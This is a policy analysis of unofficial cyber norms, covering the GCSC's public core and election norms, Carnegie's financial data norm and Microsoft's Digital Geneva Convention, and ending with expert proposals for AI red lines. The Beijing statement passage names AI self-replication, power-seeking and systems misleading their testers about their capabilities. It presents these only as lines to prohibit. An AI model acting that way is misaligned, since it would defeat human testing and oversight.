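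On the four grades of adoption, the name got no further at the UN than a mention in two drafts, but the substance did much better. Every member state, including those that never signed the Paris Call, has endorsed the aim of keeping the internet available and intact. Their endorsement of restraint is weaker, since it depends on one example in the guidance to norm 13(f) and on that norm's condition about international law. This is much less than the GCSC asked for, but it is the only version that China, Russia and the United States have all accepted.

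## Other unofficial proposals: elections, financial data and a Digital Geneva Convention

The public core norm was one of many that unofficial bodies drafted for states in these years. The GCSC published seven other norms, including one on elections. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed a norm on financial data, and Microsoft called for a treaty it called a Digital Geneva Convention.

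An earlier unofficial commission had also proposed protecting the internet's core. Two think tanks set up the Global Commission on Internet Governance in 2014 under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister. Its 2016 report, *One Internet*, called for a "social compact" on privacy and security between citizens, governments, companies and engineers. One of its dozens of recommendations was that UN members agree not to attack the internet's core infrastructure. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace says it was founded partly to continue the earlier commission's work, and Bildt became one of its advisers.

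### The election norm

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) agreed on its second norm in Bratislava on 19 and 20 May 2018. Its *Call to Protect the Electoral Infrastructure* (2018) asked state and non-state actors not to carry out, support or allow cyberattacks meant to disrupt "the technical infrastructure essential to elections, referenda or plebiscites". The explanation mentions online voter rolls, voting machines in remote areas and the companies that supply voting software. A government would break this norm by deleting a neighbour's voter roll on the eve of an election, but not by spreading false stories about a candidate.

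The norm would therefore not have covered most of what Russia did in the American election of 2016. Russian agents stole and leaked Democratic Party emails and ran fake social media accounts, neither of which disrupts the systems used to run elections. They also copied voter records in Illinois, but this left the records usable. The norm better fits an attack on Ukraine in May 2014, when hackers disabled part of the election commission's network days before a presidential vote.

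The GCSC did not explain why it left out disinformation, but it probably had two reasons. First, a norm against disinformation would have divided the commission's audience. Russia and China have long wanted international rules on "information security" that would cover what people say online as well as attacks on machines, and Western governments fear that censors would use such rules. Second, the norm would have been hard to apply, because governments often disagree about whether a foreign broadcaster's report is propaganda, while investigators can establish whether somebody deleted a voter record.

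The commission's remit, to protect the stability of cyberspace, was a further constraint. In the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Global Commission Urges Protecting Electoral Infrastructure* (2018), the commission's chair, Marina Kaljurand, justified the norm by arguing that confidence in electoral systems is part of the public's trust in cyberspace. That connection is already somewhat weak for voting machines, and it would be weaker for newspaper articles.

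The election norm covers a narrow subject, but within it is stricter than the norm on the public core. It does not require "substantial" damage, so an attempt to disrupt the voting machines in a single town would break it. It also uses "allow" where the earlier norm used "knowingly allow", so a government could arguably break it without being aware of the attack.

The GCSC was less sure of the legal basis. In 2018 it cited Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and said that its norm merely affirmed existing legal protections against outside interference. But Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force, and few lawyers would call hacking a voter roll a use of force. In its final report in 2019, the commission acknowledged that experts disagreed about the law and called election interference intolerable "whether it is considered to be a violation of international law or not". It also strengthened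 the norm's wording from "should not" to "must not", even though it had weakened its legal claim.

### What governments did with it

The Paris Call changed this norm much more than it changed the one on the public core. In the text published by the French Foreign Ministry, signatories aim to get better at preventing "malign interference by foreign actors" who use cyberattacks to undermine elections. As with the public core, the Call replaced a promise not to attack with a plan to work on defence. It also protects "electoral processes" instead of technical infrastructure. Hacking a party and leaking its emails would therefore probably count as interference under the Call, although it falls outside the GCSC's norm. But the Call does not cover a government that tampers with its own country's election, because that government is not a foreign actor.

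Some signatories read the text more broadly still. The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions* (2020) describes the Call's principles as guidance on "cyber threats and disinformation online", though the Call never mentions disinformation. Canada, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which studies foreign interference, took charge of the election principle and, according to the Paris Call website, held workshops throughout 2020 to collect effective practices. The workshops were useful to election officials, but the work did not involve asking any government to stop interfering in elections elsewhere.

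At the UN, the election norm did about as well as the public core norm. In its 2021 report, the OEWG expressed concern about attacks on critical infrastructure that undermine trust in elections, in the same sentence as its warning about the internet's availability. The GGE listed electoral processes as an example of critical infrastructure in its guidance on norm 13(f), which does call for restraint. The GGE also warned about covert information campaigns in its discussion of threats but, like the GCSC, had no norm against them.

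The GCSC seems to deserve little credit for this. The United States had designated its election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, sixteen months before the Bratislava meeting, so in the American view norm 13(f) already protected them. The UN reports also treated elections as one kind of critical infrastructure among several. The GCSC knew about the American decision and wanted a separate norm because other countries might not make the same designation.

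### The other six norms

The remaining norms appeared together in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Norm Package Singapore* (2018). The commission agreed on five of them in Singapore on 20 September. It was still discussing the sixth, on the duties of companies that make digital products, but added it before publication in November. HCSS lists France among some twenty countries whose cyber coordinators took part in the September meeting, so French officials had a chance to hear about these norms two months before France launched the Paris Call.

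| Norm | What the GCSC asked | Paris Call | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Nobody should tamper with products before release if this may substantially impair stability | Aims to strengthen supply chain security, without a ban on tampering | The UN's 2015 norms already asked states to protect the supply chain |
| Botnets | Nobody should take over the public's devices for use in attacks | No equivalent | No specific norm among the UN's 11 |
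| Vulnerability disclosure | States should have a transparent process for deciding whether to reveal flaws | The preamble encourages disclosure, but not government reviews | An EU committee proposed such reviews, but the final law omits them |
| Secure development | Companies should put security first and fix flaws promptly | Sixth aim | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 imposes similar duties |
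| Cyber hygiene | States should pass measures to ensure basic precautions | Seventh aim | NIS2 requires basic hygiene from providers of essential services |
| Private offensive operations | Non-state actors should not attack, and states should prevent them from doing so | Eighth aim, limited to hacking back | Many countries' criminal laws already forbid it |

In its 2019 briefing for ICANN, the GCSC said that the Paris Call refers to five of the commission's eight norms. The table supports that count if "refers to" means dealing with the same subjects, which are the public core, elections, product security, cyber hygiene and hacking back. The commission had first counted six, perhaps because the Call's preamble mentions the disclosure of flaws.

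But only the Call's clause on the public core copies the GCSC's wording at any length. The norms on the public core and elections mainly asked states not to attack, and the Call turned them into aims about prevention. The other three changed less because they already asked for precautions or for the policing of private companies. The Call still changed the norm on hacking back. Its version covers companies that act for themselves or for other private parties, which leaves governments free to hire contractors.

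The norms on tampering, botnets and vulnerability disclosure, which are missing from the five, would have restricted intelligence services the most, even though the GCSC had made generous exceptions for those services. Besides the exceptions for espionage and undisclosed flaws, it let states install software on the devices of chosen adversaries. In 2019 the commission narrowed the botnet norm further, so that it covered "the general public's" devices rather than "others'".

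The EU's laws on product security and hygiene are the best results in the table, but they are poor evidence of the GCSC's influence. Regulators had many reasons of their own to want safer products, and engineers had recommended both practices for years. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a GCSC commissioner, was fairly modest about what the commission had added to the UN's norms. In *Cybersecurity, Internet Governance, and the Multistakeholder Approach* (2021), he listed its additions as the public core, cyber hygiene and the extension of norms to non-state actors.

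### Carnegie's norm on financial data

In February 2016 hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank and tried to steal about a billion dollars through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The Carnegie Endowment had begun a project on the cybersecurity of the financial system a few months earlier, and it proposed a norm a year after the theft.

*Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer, Levite and Perkovich, 2017) proposes a norm under which a state must not deliberately corrupt the data or algorithms of financial institutions, or knowingly support anyone who does. If such manipulation came from a state's territory or citizens, that state would also have to respond promptly to other states' requests for help, as far as the law permits. States would be expected to apply existing security standards to their financial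 sectors, so that banks would not rely on the norm and neglect their own defences.

The norm protects the integrity of financial data but not its availability or confidentiality. A government could still read foreign bank records, or flood a bank's website with traffic, as Iranian hackers did to American banks in 2012. Maurer and colleagues chose integrity because false records are harder to repair than an outage. Rules on settlement finality can make the repair even harder, since they make completed payments irrevocable. A bank that cannot trust its own records might also fail and spread panic abroad, whereas an attack on a power grid mostly affects one country and its neighbours.

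The duty to help was meant to get around the difficulty of proving who is behind an attack. The victim can ask for help from the country the attack seems to come from without accusing anyone. A government that claims to support the norm then has to respond or explain why it won't.

Maurer and colleagues believed that the major powers already more or less followed the norm. The United States had reportedly refrained from cyberattacks on Saddam Hussein's financial systems. Russia had included the undisturbed flow of financial information in a 2011 draft convention, and China wanted a larger role for its currency. States with few ties to the world economy had less reason to comply, and Carnegie did not expect them to. This was realistic, since American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the Bangladesh theft. The norm was supposed to unite the other states against such attackers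 and give them a clearer basis for retaliating.

Carnegie wanted its norm against manipulating financial data to apply in war, where the law was unsettled, as well as in peacetime. This made the norm harder to accept. The United States regards "war-sustaining" activities as legitimate military targets, which could include an enemy's banks. Carnegie suggested that the United States could keep this doctrine for bank buildings and give up only the manipulation of data. A military lawyer might find it odd to let an army bomb a bank but not alter its accounts. Carnegie argued that false data could damage the attacker's own economy too, and that countries need money to rebuild after a war.

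### Did Carnegie influence the G20?

In a communiqué issued on 18 March 2017, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors warned that malicious use of information technology could "endanger financial stability". Carnegie's white paper, which proposed a norm with the same purpose, was published on 27 March, so it is unlikely to have prompted the warning. Carnegie's experts described the norm as the next step after the communiqué. On 5 April, Maurer and Nyikos (2017) addressed the proposal to the G20's heads of state in *Toward A Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*.

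The Carnegie Endowment held a launch event in Washington on 19 June. Its Chinese-language notice for the event, *文件发布:《迈向反对操纵财务数据的完整性的全球规范》* (2017), likewise describes the white paper as building on the communiqué. Michael Chertoff, a co-chair of the GCSC, opened the event, and Duncan Hollis, who had written about cyber norms with Martha Finnemore, moderated it. The people drafting these norms clearly knew each other, so their proposals could have influenced one another before publication.

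Carnegie may also have helped earlier to put cybersecurity in finance on the G20's agenda. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *International strategy to better protect the financial system against cyber threats*, the project's first step was to propose that the G20 begin work on the subject. The paper then discusses March 2017, when G20 ministers started such work by asking the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to survey existing rules and report by October. The order of events alone can't prove that the proposal influenced the ministers.

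But the communiqué does not contain the norm itself, a promise of restraint. The ministers said they would promote resilience against malicious activity, "including from countries outside the G20", but made no commitment about their own governments' operations. Finance ministers were poorly placed to make one, because armed forces and intelligence services carry out most state cyberattacks. Carnegie was right to turn to the heads of state, but they did not adopt the norm at their Hamburg summit in July 2017, and no later G20 summit seems to have done so.

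Banks gained some protection in 2021, when the reports of both UN groups gave financial services as an example of critical infrastructure. Norm 13(f) therefore covers banks, at least where a state agrees that they are critical. But the reports do not single out data integrity, and 13(f) still permits attacks that international law allows, including the wartime attacks that Carnegie wanted to rule out.

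### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Microsoft asked governments to go much further and negotiate a binding treaty to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. Its president, Brad Smith, made the proposal at a security conference in San Francisco on 14 February 2017. He called the treaty a Digital Geneva Convention, after the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in war.

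Under Smith's proposal, states would not attack technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure. They would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding or exploiting them. They would also exercise restraint in developing cyberweapons, try to stop their spread, and help companies recover from attacks. An independent organisation would investigate major attacks and publish evidence about which states were responsible. Smith compared this organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

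He also asked technology companies, including his own, to become a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that would defend customers everywhere and never help a government attack them.

This was a change of approach for Microsoft, which had published its own proposals for voluntary norms in 2014 and 2016. Scott Charney, the 2016 paper's lead author, became a GCSC commissioner, and Microsoft was one of the GCSC's first funders. In February 2017 the company called for a treaty and, within days, helped to launch the GCSC to write voluntary norms. A company can sensibly support both, though the commission turned out to be more productive than the call for a treaty.

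The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 seemed to support Smith. It spread through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use until somebody stole and leaked the agency's tools. Microsoft could argue that hoarding flaws had harmed hospitals and businesses around the world, though critics could reply that Microsoft had written the faulty software.

### Why no treaty followed

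Only governments can negotiate a treaty, and none took up Microsoft's proposal. Canada convened the negotiations that the campaign against landmines wanted, but Smith had no equivalent sponsor. The governments most sympathetic to his aims were mostly Western ones, which preferred voluntary norms and feared that treaty talks would let Russia and China demand control over online content. Russia wanted a different treaty. The UN talks collapsed over existing law in June 2017, four months after the speech.

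States would have found the proposal's content difficult to accept in any case. A duty to report flaws to software makers would have deprived intelligence services of one of their main tools. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) asked only for a process in which a government could still decide to keep a flaw secret. An independent investigator would also have taken over the decision of whom to blame for an attack, which governments guard closely. The commission noted that attributing an attack to a state "is often a political act", with no agreed standard of proof.

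The proposal also looked self-interested, since a technology company was asking states not to attack technology companies. Microsoft's customers would have benefited too, but a government could dismiss the proposal more easily than a text from former ministers and engineers with no product to sell.

Governments have since shown that they can agree on a cyber treaty when it restricts criminals rather than states. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, which covers police cooperation but does not prohibit cyberattacks by states.

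### The part that companies could adopt

Smith had more success with his request to the industry. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies, including Facebook, Cisco and Nokia, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their customers, help users and developers defend themselves, and cooperate with each other. They also promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent" citizens and businesses. Apple, Google and Amazon were not among the first signatories. Membership later grew to more than 150 companies.

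The accord kept Smith's idea of neutrality but could not include his demands on states. It has no inspectors or penalties, and its use of the word "innocent" would allow a company to help its government against a target that both consider guilty. Still, the signatories made a promise about their own conduct. The Paris Call's clause on the public core contains no such promise from the states that signed it. The promise was probably easier for companies to make than for states, because most of the signatories sell cyber defence and would lose foreign customers if caught helping with attacks.

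The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) also claimed some credit for the accord. At the launch of the commission's final report, its co-chair Latha Reddy cited the accord as evidence that others had endorsed the commission's principles. The accord's original text can't have relied on them much, because the GCSC had published only the public core norm when the companies signed, and its four principles came out more than a year later. The signatories' group did later send comments to the GCSC.

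Smith's investigating body also had a modest successor in the CyberPeace Institute, a nongovernmental organisation in Geneva that Microsoft helped to fund. It began work in 2019, and the GCSC described it as an effort to monitor and expose large attacks more systematically. The institute can publish its findings, but no treaty obliges states to cooperate with it.

### How the three proposals differ

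| | Election norm | Financial data norm | Digital Geneva Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Equipment and software essential to voting | Integrity of financial data, in peace and war | Attacks on civilians, companies and infrastructure, plus software flaws and cyberweapons |
| Sponsor | A commission with government funding | A think tank | A company |
| Demand | A voluntary promise not to disrupt elections | A voluntary promise, with a duty to help victims | A binding treaty and an independent investigator |
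| Adoption by governments | Endorsed as protection in the Paris Call, and as restraint through the guidance on 13(f) | The UN endorsed protection for financial services, but not the norm's own text | None for the treaty |

Governments did not adopt Carnegie's norm, even though it covered only one property of one kind of data and Carnegie's experts could argue that the major powers already complied. The wartime clause probably hurt its chances, because it went beyond existing practice in the situation where armed forces most want to keep their options open. The election norm left governments more freedom, because it does not cover most of what they do to influence foreign elections and they could support secure voting without discussing their own intelligence services.

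The sponsors also had different access to governments. In The Strategist's *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (2019), a GCSC member described the commission as "originally convened by the Dutch government". It also had French funding, and France then wrote the Paris Call, which took up its norms. Carnegie had to persuade a summit of twenty leaders with many other things to discuss. Microsoft had excellent access and contributed to the Paris Call, but it did not get a treaty.

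Of the three proposals, the election norm had the best-placed sponsor and also required the least, so these cases cannot show which factor mattered more.

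## Did the commission cause the adoption, and did conduct change?

The Dutch and French governments helped pay for the GCSC and did the most to spread its norm, so it is possible that governments would have adopted much the same text without the commission. Whether the norm changed anyone's behavior is a separate question. Governments can endorse a norm without following it, and they can leave the internet's core alone for reasons unrelated to any norm.

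### The argument from state sponsorship

The sceptical argument is that the commission merely promoted Dutch policy. A Dutch state advisory council framed the idea in 2015, and the foreign minister who received its report later launched the commission. The Dutch and French foreign ministries helped to fund the commission, and their governments then promoted its text, France through the Paris Call and the Netherlands at the UN. If this argument is right, anyone hoping to repeat the commission's success would first need a government that already agreed with them.

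The first premise is true, but it makes the council sound less independent of the government than it was. WRR (2015), the council's own policy brief, describes it as an independent body that advises the government "both on request and on its own initiative". The council's recommendation was also inconvenient for the Dutch state, which has its own intelligence services. The commission traced the idea to a 2006 civil society charter.

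The Dutch government did adopt the idea, however. Bert Koenders, the foreign minister, called the council's work "a report of great interest", according to Security Delta's *Towards a New International Agenda for Internet Governance*. In May 2016 he sent parliament the cabinet's formal response (Koenders, 2016, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). He wrote on behalf of several other ministers, including the defence minister, whose forces would be among those that had to hold back. The International Cyber Strategy of February 2017 said that the Netherlands recognised the need to "exercise restraint" in activities that could affect the public core.

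The evidence that most weakens the case for the commission's influence is an article reposted that August by the website Strategic Study India (2017). It reports that the Dutch government had already submitted a proposal for a norm on the public core to the UN expert group of 2016–17. That group failed in June 2017, five months before the commission published its text in New Delhi, so the Netherlands was asking other governments for such a norm before the commission had one to offer.

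On the second premise, insiders disagree about who started the commission. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a commissioner, wrote in an article republished by HCSS that the Dutch government began looking into an independent commission after the Hague conference of April 2015. In the final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, the co-chairs called it a "civil society initiative" and thanked the secretariat for helping to create it. Joseph Nye, a political scientist and fellow commissioner, wrote that a Dutch think tank initiated the commission "with strong support from the Dutch government", in his foreword to *New Conditions and Constellations in Cyber* (2021), a collection of papers edited by Klimburg, the commission's director. These accounts are compatible if the ministry wanted a commission and the think tank built it. None of them contradicts the premise, since Koenders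 launched the commission in any case.

The third premise is also true, but funding the commission did not reliably lead states to agree with it. Estonia and Japan sponsored the commission, yet in 2020 both criticised the related idea of infrastructure that belongs to no single country. Germany and Brazil, which supported the public core at the UN, are not listed among the commission's partners, sponsors or supporters.

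The fourth premise holds for the Paris Call and the UN but not for the EU, where Marietje Schaake, a member of the commission that drafted the norm, brought it to the European Parliament herself. She is Dutch but was acting as an MEP, not for the Dutch government. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, also stressed the importance of the public core when she opened the 2019 Internet Governance Forum, according to IGF's *Non-interference with the Public Core of the Internet* (2021).

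The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a government may want something and still need help to get it. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two Dutch attempts. The Netherlands tried without the commission in the expert group of 2016–17 and got nothing. It tried again in 2020 with the commission's sentence and got most of the substance into two UN reports. The comparison is weak, because the earlier group collapsed over international law and every other proposal put to it failed too.

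### What the commission added

The better reply to the sceptic is that the commission changed the text it inherited. It added a threshold of harm, applied the norm to private actors as well as governments, and defined the public core in technical detail. It also referred to the internet's "general availability or integrity", a phrase that the Dutch recommendation of 2015 did not contain. If the commission did more than publicise an existing proposal, some of these additions should appear in the texts that governments adopted.

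| Addition | Paris Call | EU law | UN reports of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "General availability or integrity" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Damage must be intentional and substantial | Kept | Dropped | "Substantial" dropped; norm 13(f) already had "intentionally" |
| Private actors covered | Yes, since signatories aim to prevent the activity whoever carries it out | No prohibition on anyone | No, the norm addresses states |
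| Technical definition | Not included | Replaced with a short list of examples | Not included |

Only the phrase survived everywhere, and its origin is slightly uncertain. In *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, Broeders defines the core as the "general availability and integrity" of the internet's forwarding and naming functions. He cites both the commission and his own 2017 article for this definition. He and the commission were working on the same subject that year, so one may have taken the words from the other, or they may have arrived at them together.

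The threshold survived only in the Paris Call, but it may have been the commission's most useful contribution. Broeders explains it as a concession to the many states that let their armed forces and intelligence agencies operate through the internet's protocols but would not approve of serious damage across borders. His 2015 wording, which ruled out any government intervention, would have prohibited much of what those agencies do, and it is unlikely that 51 governments would have signed that version in Paris. However, the Dutch foreign ministry could have softened the text without the commission, and may have done so in its proposal to the expert group.

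The commission also had members a Dutch ministry could not have supplied. Two commissioners were Chinese, one was Russian, and two were Indian, including a co-chair. Their names made it harder to dismiss the norm as a European project. But there is little sign that they changed their governments' positions. China asked the UN to leave out the term "public core", and Russia used the term to argue for a treaty that the commission did not want. There were also British and American commissioners, and both governments raised objections in 2020. The commissioners served as individuals, so the diversity of their nationalities is poor evidence that the commission influenced governments.

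### How to tell an author from an amplifier

The Dutch proposal of 2016–17 would be the most revealing document. If it already had the threshold and the phrase about availability and integrity, the commission mostly amplified a government text. If it repeated the council's 2015 wording, the commission deserves credit for a version that governments could sign. The working papers behind the Paris Call would also help, especially a draft written before French officials saw the commission's text. Endorsements from governments with no tie to the commission would be stronger evidence than those from its funders, provided the governments explained why they had changed their minds.

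Instead, many of the available claims of influence come from people involved in the commission. *Reflections from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, published by the Internet Society, one of the commission's first funders, says "not without pride" that the commission was demonstrating "norm entrepreneurship". Alexander Klimburg, the commission's director, wrote in his volume that governments and others had widely supported norms such as the one on the public core "both in spirit, and, sometimes, in letter", which is a fair summary of the table above. Nye was less careful in the same volume. He wrote that the Paris Call adopted six of the commission's norms in 2019, although France launched it in 2018 and the commission itself had cut the count to five.

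The commission's co-chairs also wrote in their preface that the commission was "widely considered to have been a success", including in academic literature, and cited one article. That article, Eggenschwiler's *Expert commissions and norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace* (2020), reviewed earlier research and case materials. Eggenschwiler found that the commission had influenced the debate and the politics around it within a short time, but that it had "struggled to effect far-reaching systemic change", a finding the co-chairs did not mention. Her article appeared in May 2020, before the UN reports, so it may understate the commission's political success. It is still the most independent assessment of the commission's influence discussed here.

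The commission seems to have written much of the wording and helped spread the idea. The Dutch government had the idea first and would have kept promoting it without the commission. But it probably would have had less success with the 2015 text, and the EU law might not mention the public core if Schaake had not been a commissioner. The sceptic is right that the commission never had to persuade its most important ally.

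### The attacks that the commission counted

Broeders notes that a norm among states is real only if states follow it. Nye agreed that the important question had become whether norms would change anyone's behaviour, rather than which norms to write.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace tried once to review the record, in a statement of September 2021. It wrote that in the "vast majority" of past cases where the norm might apply, the interference had been attributed to state-backed or state-affiliated organisations. It counted only one case, the 2016 attack on Dyn, as probably the work of criminals. The commission used this tally to answer Russia, which had named cybercriminals as a threat to the internet's public core.

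The tally supports that point, but it is a poor measure of compliance. The commission did not say how many cases it had counted, who had attributed them, or to which states. The tally included interference "whether intentional or not", although the norm covers only intentional damage. The commission named only four incidents, and two of them, the attack on Dyn and the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, happened before the norm existed.

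The other two came afterwards. DNSpionage dates from November 2018, the month France launched the Paris Call. The attack on Netnod, a Swedish company that runs internet exchange points and name servers, followed between December 2018 and January 2019. The 2021 forum session run by the commission's staff listed it as a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly gets between two parties and can read or change what they send each other. An attacker who alters the DNS entry for a company's mail server can redirect its traffic to their own machine, copy the passwords, and pass everything on so that users notice nothing.

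The commission's 2021 statement associates the Netnod attack with "forging a widely used software validation certificate". Kleinwächter had used those same words in late 2017, a year before the attack, in his article about the New Delhi meeting. The commission seems to have reused an old sentence and attached a new example to it. The slip is small, but it suggests that nobody was keeping a careful record of incidents.

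It is unclear whether either attack broke the norm. Both targeted naming systems, which belong to the public core on any definition, but if the attackers only wanted to read messages, they probably stayed within what the norm allows for espionage. According to the forum session, attacks like these "undermine the general availability of the Internet", which is hard to reconcile with an attack that works best when everything stays online. As with DigiNotar, a more convincing objection is that they weaken trust in the whole system, though an accused government would reply that it was only after a few targets.

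In the first two incidents after the commission's norm appeared, attackers kept using the core for their own purposes, but it is not clear that anyone violated it.

### Cables, routes and shutdowns

The forum session also counted cable cutting as an attack on the internet's availability. The commission's definition covers undersea cables and their landing stations if the cables serve regions or populations and not just one company's customers. Intent is the main difficulty, because the damage looks much the same whether a ship drags its anchor across a cable by accident or on purpose. The threshold is also uncertain, because operators can often reroute traffic over other cables, so a cut slows the internet for many people without disconnecting them.

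Even a government that could prove intent would have trouble using the UN's version of the norm. Norm 13(f) prohibits certain "ICT activity" (use of information and communications technology) that damages critical infrastructure, and cutting a cable with an anchor is not obviously ICT activity. The commission wrote only "activity", so its version covers damage done with an anchor as well as with malware. States lost that broader coverage when they moved the idea under 13(f), so a government that wants to condemn physical sabotage of a cable would do better to rely on other rules.

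False routing announcements are far more common than serious attacks on the core. Broeders writes that hijacks and leaks have long troubled the internet and that most are unintentional. A single router's announcement can affect routing everywhere because no router has authority over the others. A government can exploit this to draw traffic through its own country, read it, and then call the diversion a mistake. Engineers have made routing safer by checking announcements cryptographically. If hijacks become rarer, these checks may be the reason, and nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether any intelligence service had shown restraint.

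The intent behind a national shutdown is usually plain, because a government orders its providers to disconnect. In Klimburg's collection, Moses Owiny and Sheetal Kumar examine how shutdowns in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Uganda "undermine cyberstability". As with Egypt's shutdown in 2011, it is unclear whether the norm applies to what a government does to its own network. The speakers at the 2021 session were cautious about a related practice, building separate national segments of the internet, and said only that it went against "the spirit of the norm". Broeders thought Russia's plan for such a segment was, for now, more a geopolitical gesture than a technical reality.

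### Who cites the norm when assigning blame?

Another test of the norm's effect is whether governments mention it when they accuse each other. In its 2019 report, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace wrote that states might put a norm into practice by "citing a norm's provisions when attributing attacks or taking diplomatic action".

The commission's 2021 statement on the public core lists endorsements by the EU, the UN groups and the supporters of the Paris Call, but names no government that had used the norm to condemn an attack. It says the "logical approach" would be for states, companies and civil society to identify and condemn all attempts at interference. At the forum session that December, participants asked civil society to keep calling out violations, but asked governments to show restraint and help others improve their defences. They also called for more work on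 what constitutes a violation, since it is difficult to accuse a state of breaking the norm when the norm's supporters have not agreed on what would break it.

No one kept records that would show a trend either. In its 2019 report, the commission said that the UN's norms and its own had already been violated, but that reporting on violations was "anecdotal rather than comprehensive". It asked independent organisations to collect and publish cases systematically. The commission's own tally stops in 2021, the last year of its secretariat. In 2025 UN members repeated their warning about attacks on the internet's general availability, but this is only weak evidence that the problem was not going away, because diplomats often copy agreed language from one report to the next.

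### Why quiet years prove little

Broeders calls an attack on the public core a "high impact, low probability" event. He wrote in 2021 that a determined attack through routing or the DNS could do much more damage than any attack so far. He added that experts consider weaknesses in these systems more useful for sabotage than for gathering intelligence. The absence of such an attack did not reassure him. He pointed out that the US National Security Agency had warned of "viral infection" of computers in 1985, before the Morris worm showed the danger was real.

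Compliance is very hard to infer when the events a norm prohibits are rare. Suppose that without a norm, grave attacks on the core would occur at random, on average once every 20 years. The chance of a decade without one would be about 61 per cent. Even if the norm halved the risk, that chance would rise only to about 78 per cent. A quiet decade would be likely in both cases, so it would be only weak evidence that the norm worked. These figures are invented, but any low rate gives a similar result.

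Very little conduct is both serious enough to breach the norm and common enough to measure statistically. Lesser attacks are more frequent, but the norm permits most of them because they fall below its threshold.

### A ban on what nobody wanted to do?

A harsher critic might say that the norm forbids only what no state wanted to do anyway. Governments depend on the internet too, and one that broke it for everyone would damage its own banks, businesses and armed forces. The commission set the threshold high enough to exclude espionage and limited attacks, which left only attacks that would also harm the attacker. It acknowledged in 2019 that if everyone already behaves in a certain way, a written norm is "simply codifying existing practice".

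There is much truth in this, but it goes too far. If no state saw any use in attacking the core, none would mind promising not to, yet Broeders reports that some states object on national security grounds. A state with little internet traffic of its own, or one that is losing a war, might also judge the damage worthwhile. The norm probably matches what most governments already prefer in peacetime and requires additional restraint from a few of them, or from all of them in a crisis.

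Defenders of the norm reply that writing it down makes a breach easier to condemn, because a government that protests can concentrate on establishing what happened and doesn't also have to persuade others that it was wrong. Nye similarly argued that violations do not make norms irrelevant, since norms create expectations to which states can hold each other and help to legitimise enforcement. The commission thought it useful for even likely violators to accept a norm, because they would then find it harder to call a later protest illegitimate. China and Russia accepted the UN's version in 2021.

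This is the best argument for the norm, and it doesn't depend on showing that conduct has changed. But governments get the benefit it describes only if they cite the norm when someone violates it. The commission itself warned that without consequences for violators, norms become "little more than words on paper".

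## Expert proposals for AI red lines and what governments have taken from them

Governments have accepted few of the many AI red lines that experts have proposed. The GCSC's norm on the public core was a single sentence, so its wording is easy to trace from New Delhi to later texts in Paris, Brussels and New York. In contrast, several groups have written overlapping lists of AI red lines, and it is hard to find any of their phrases in an official text.

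The proposals restrict either how people use AI or what AI systems are able to do. For example, a ban on social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour, restricts a use, while a ban on systems that can copy themselves to other computers without permission restricts a capability. A developer could violate a capability ban before anyone was harmed. Governments have mostly restricted uses, whereas scientists have worried more about capabilities.

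### Five lines from Beijing

In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of closed meetings. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit. The signatories of the resulting statement included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

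The statement contains five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. None should act to unduly increase its own power and influence. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. Developers learn what a system can do mainly by testing it, so if a system could reliably fool its testers, nobody could check the other lines.

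The scientists had no mandate from any government. They asked states to register the largest AI models and training runs, so that somebody would know where to look for a breach. A later dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with emergencies and ways for countries to verify each other's safety claims. Another, in Shanghai in July 2025, again called for global, verifiable red lines.

The dialogues' main strength is agreement between Chinese and Western scientists. But that agreement may not extend to their governments, since the GCSC's Chinese and Russian members did not win their own governments' support for its norms.

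### A campaign with a deadline

The best-known proposal is a short public letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it in September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary, according to the press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). The letter urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and says the agreement should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The GCSC asked only for a voluntary norm and set no date.

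More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed at the launch, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed again. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed. The organisations included Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, and the CyberPeace Institute, the Geneva body that Microsoft had helped fund.

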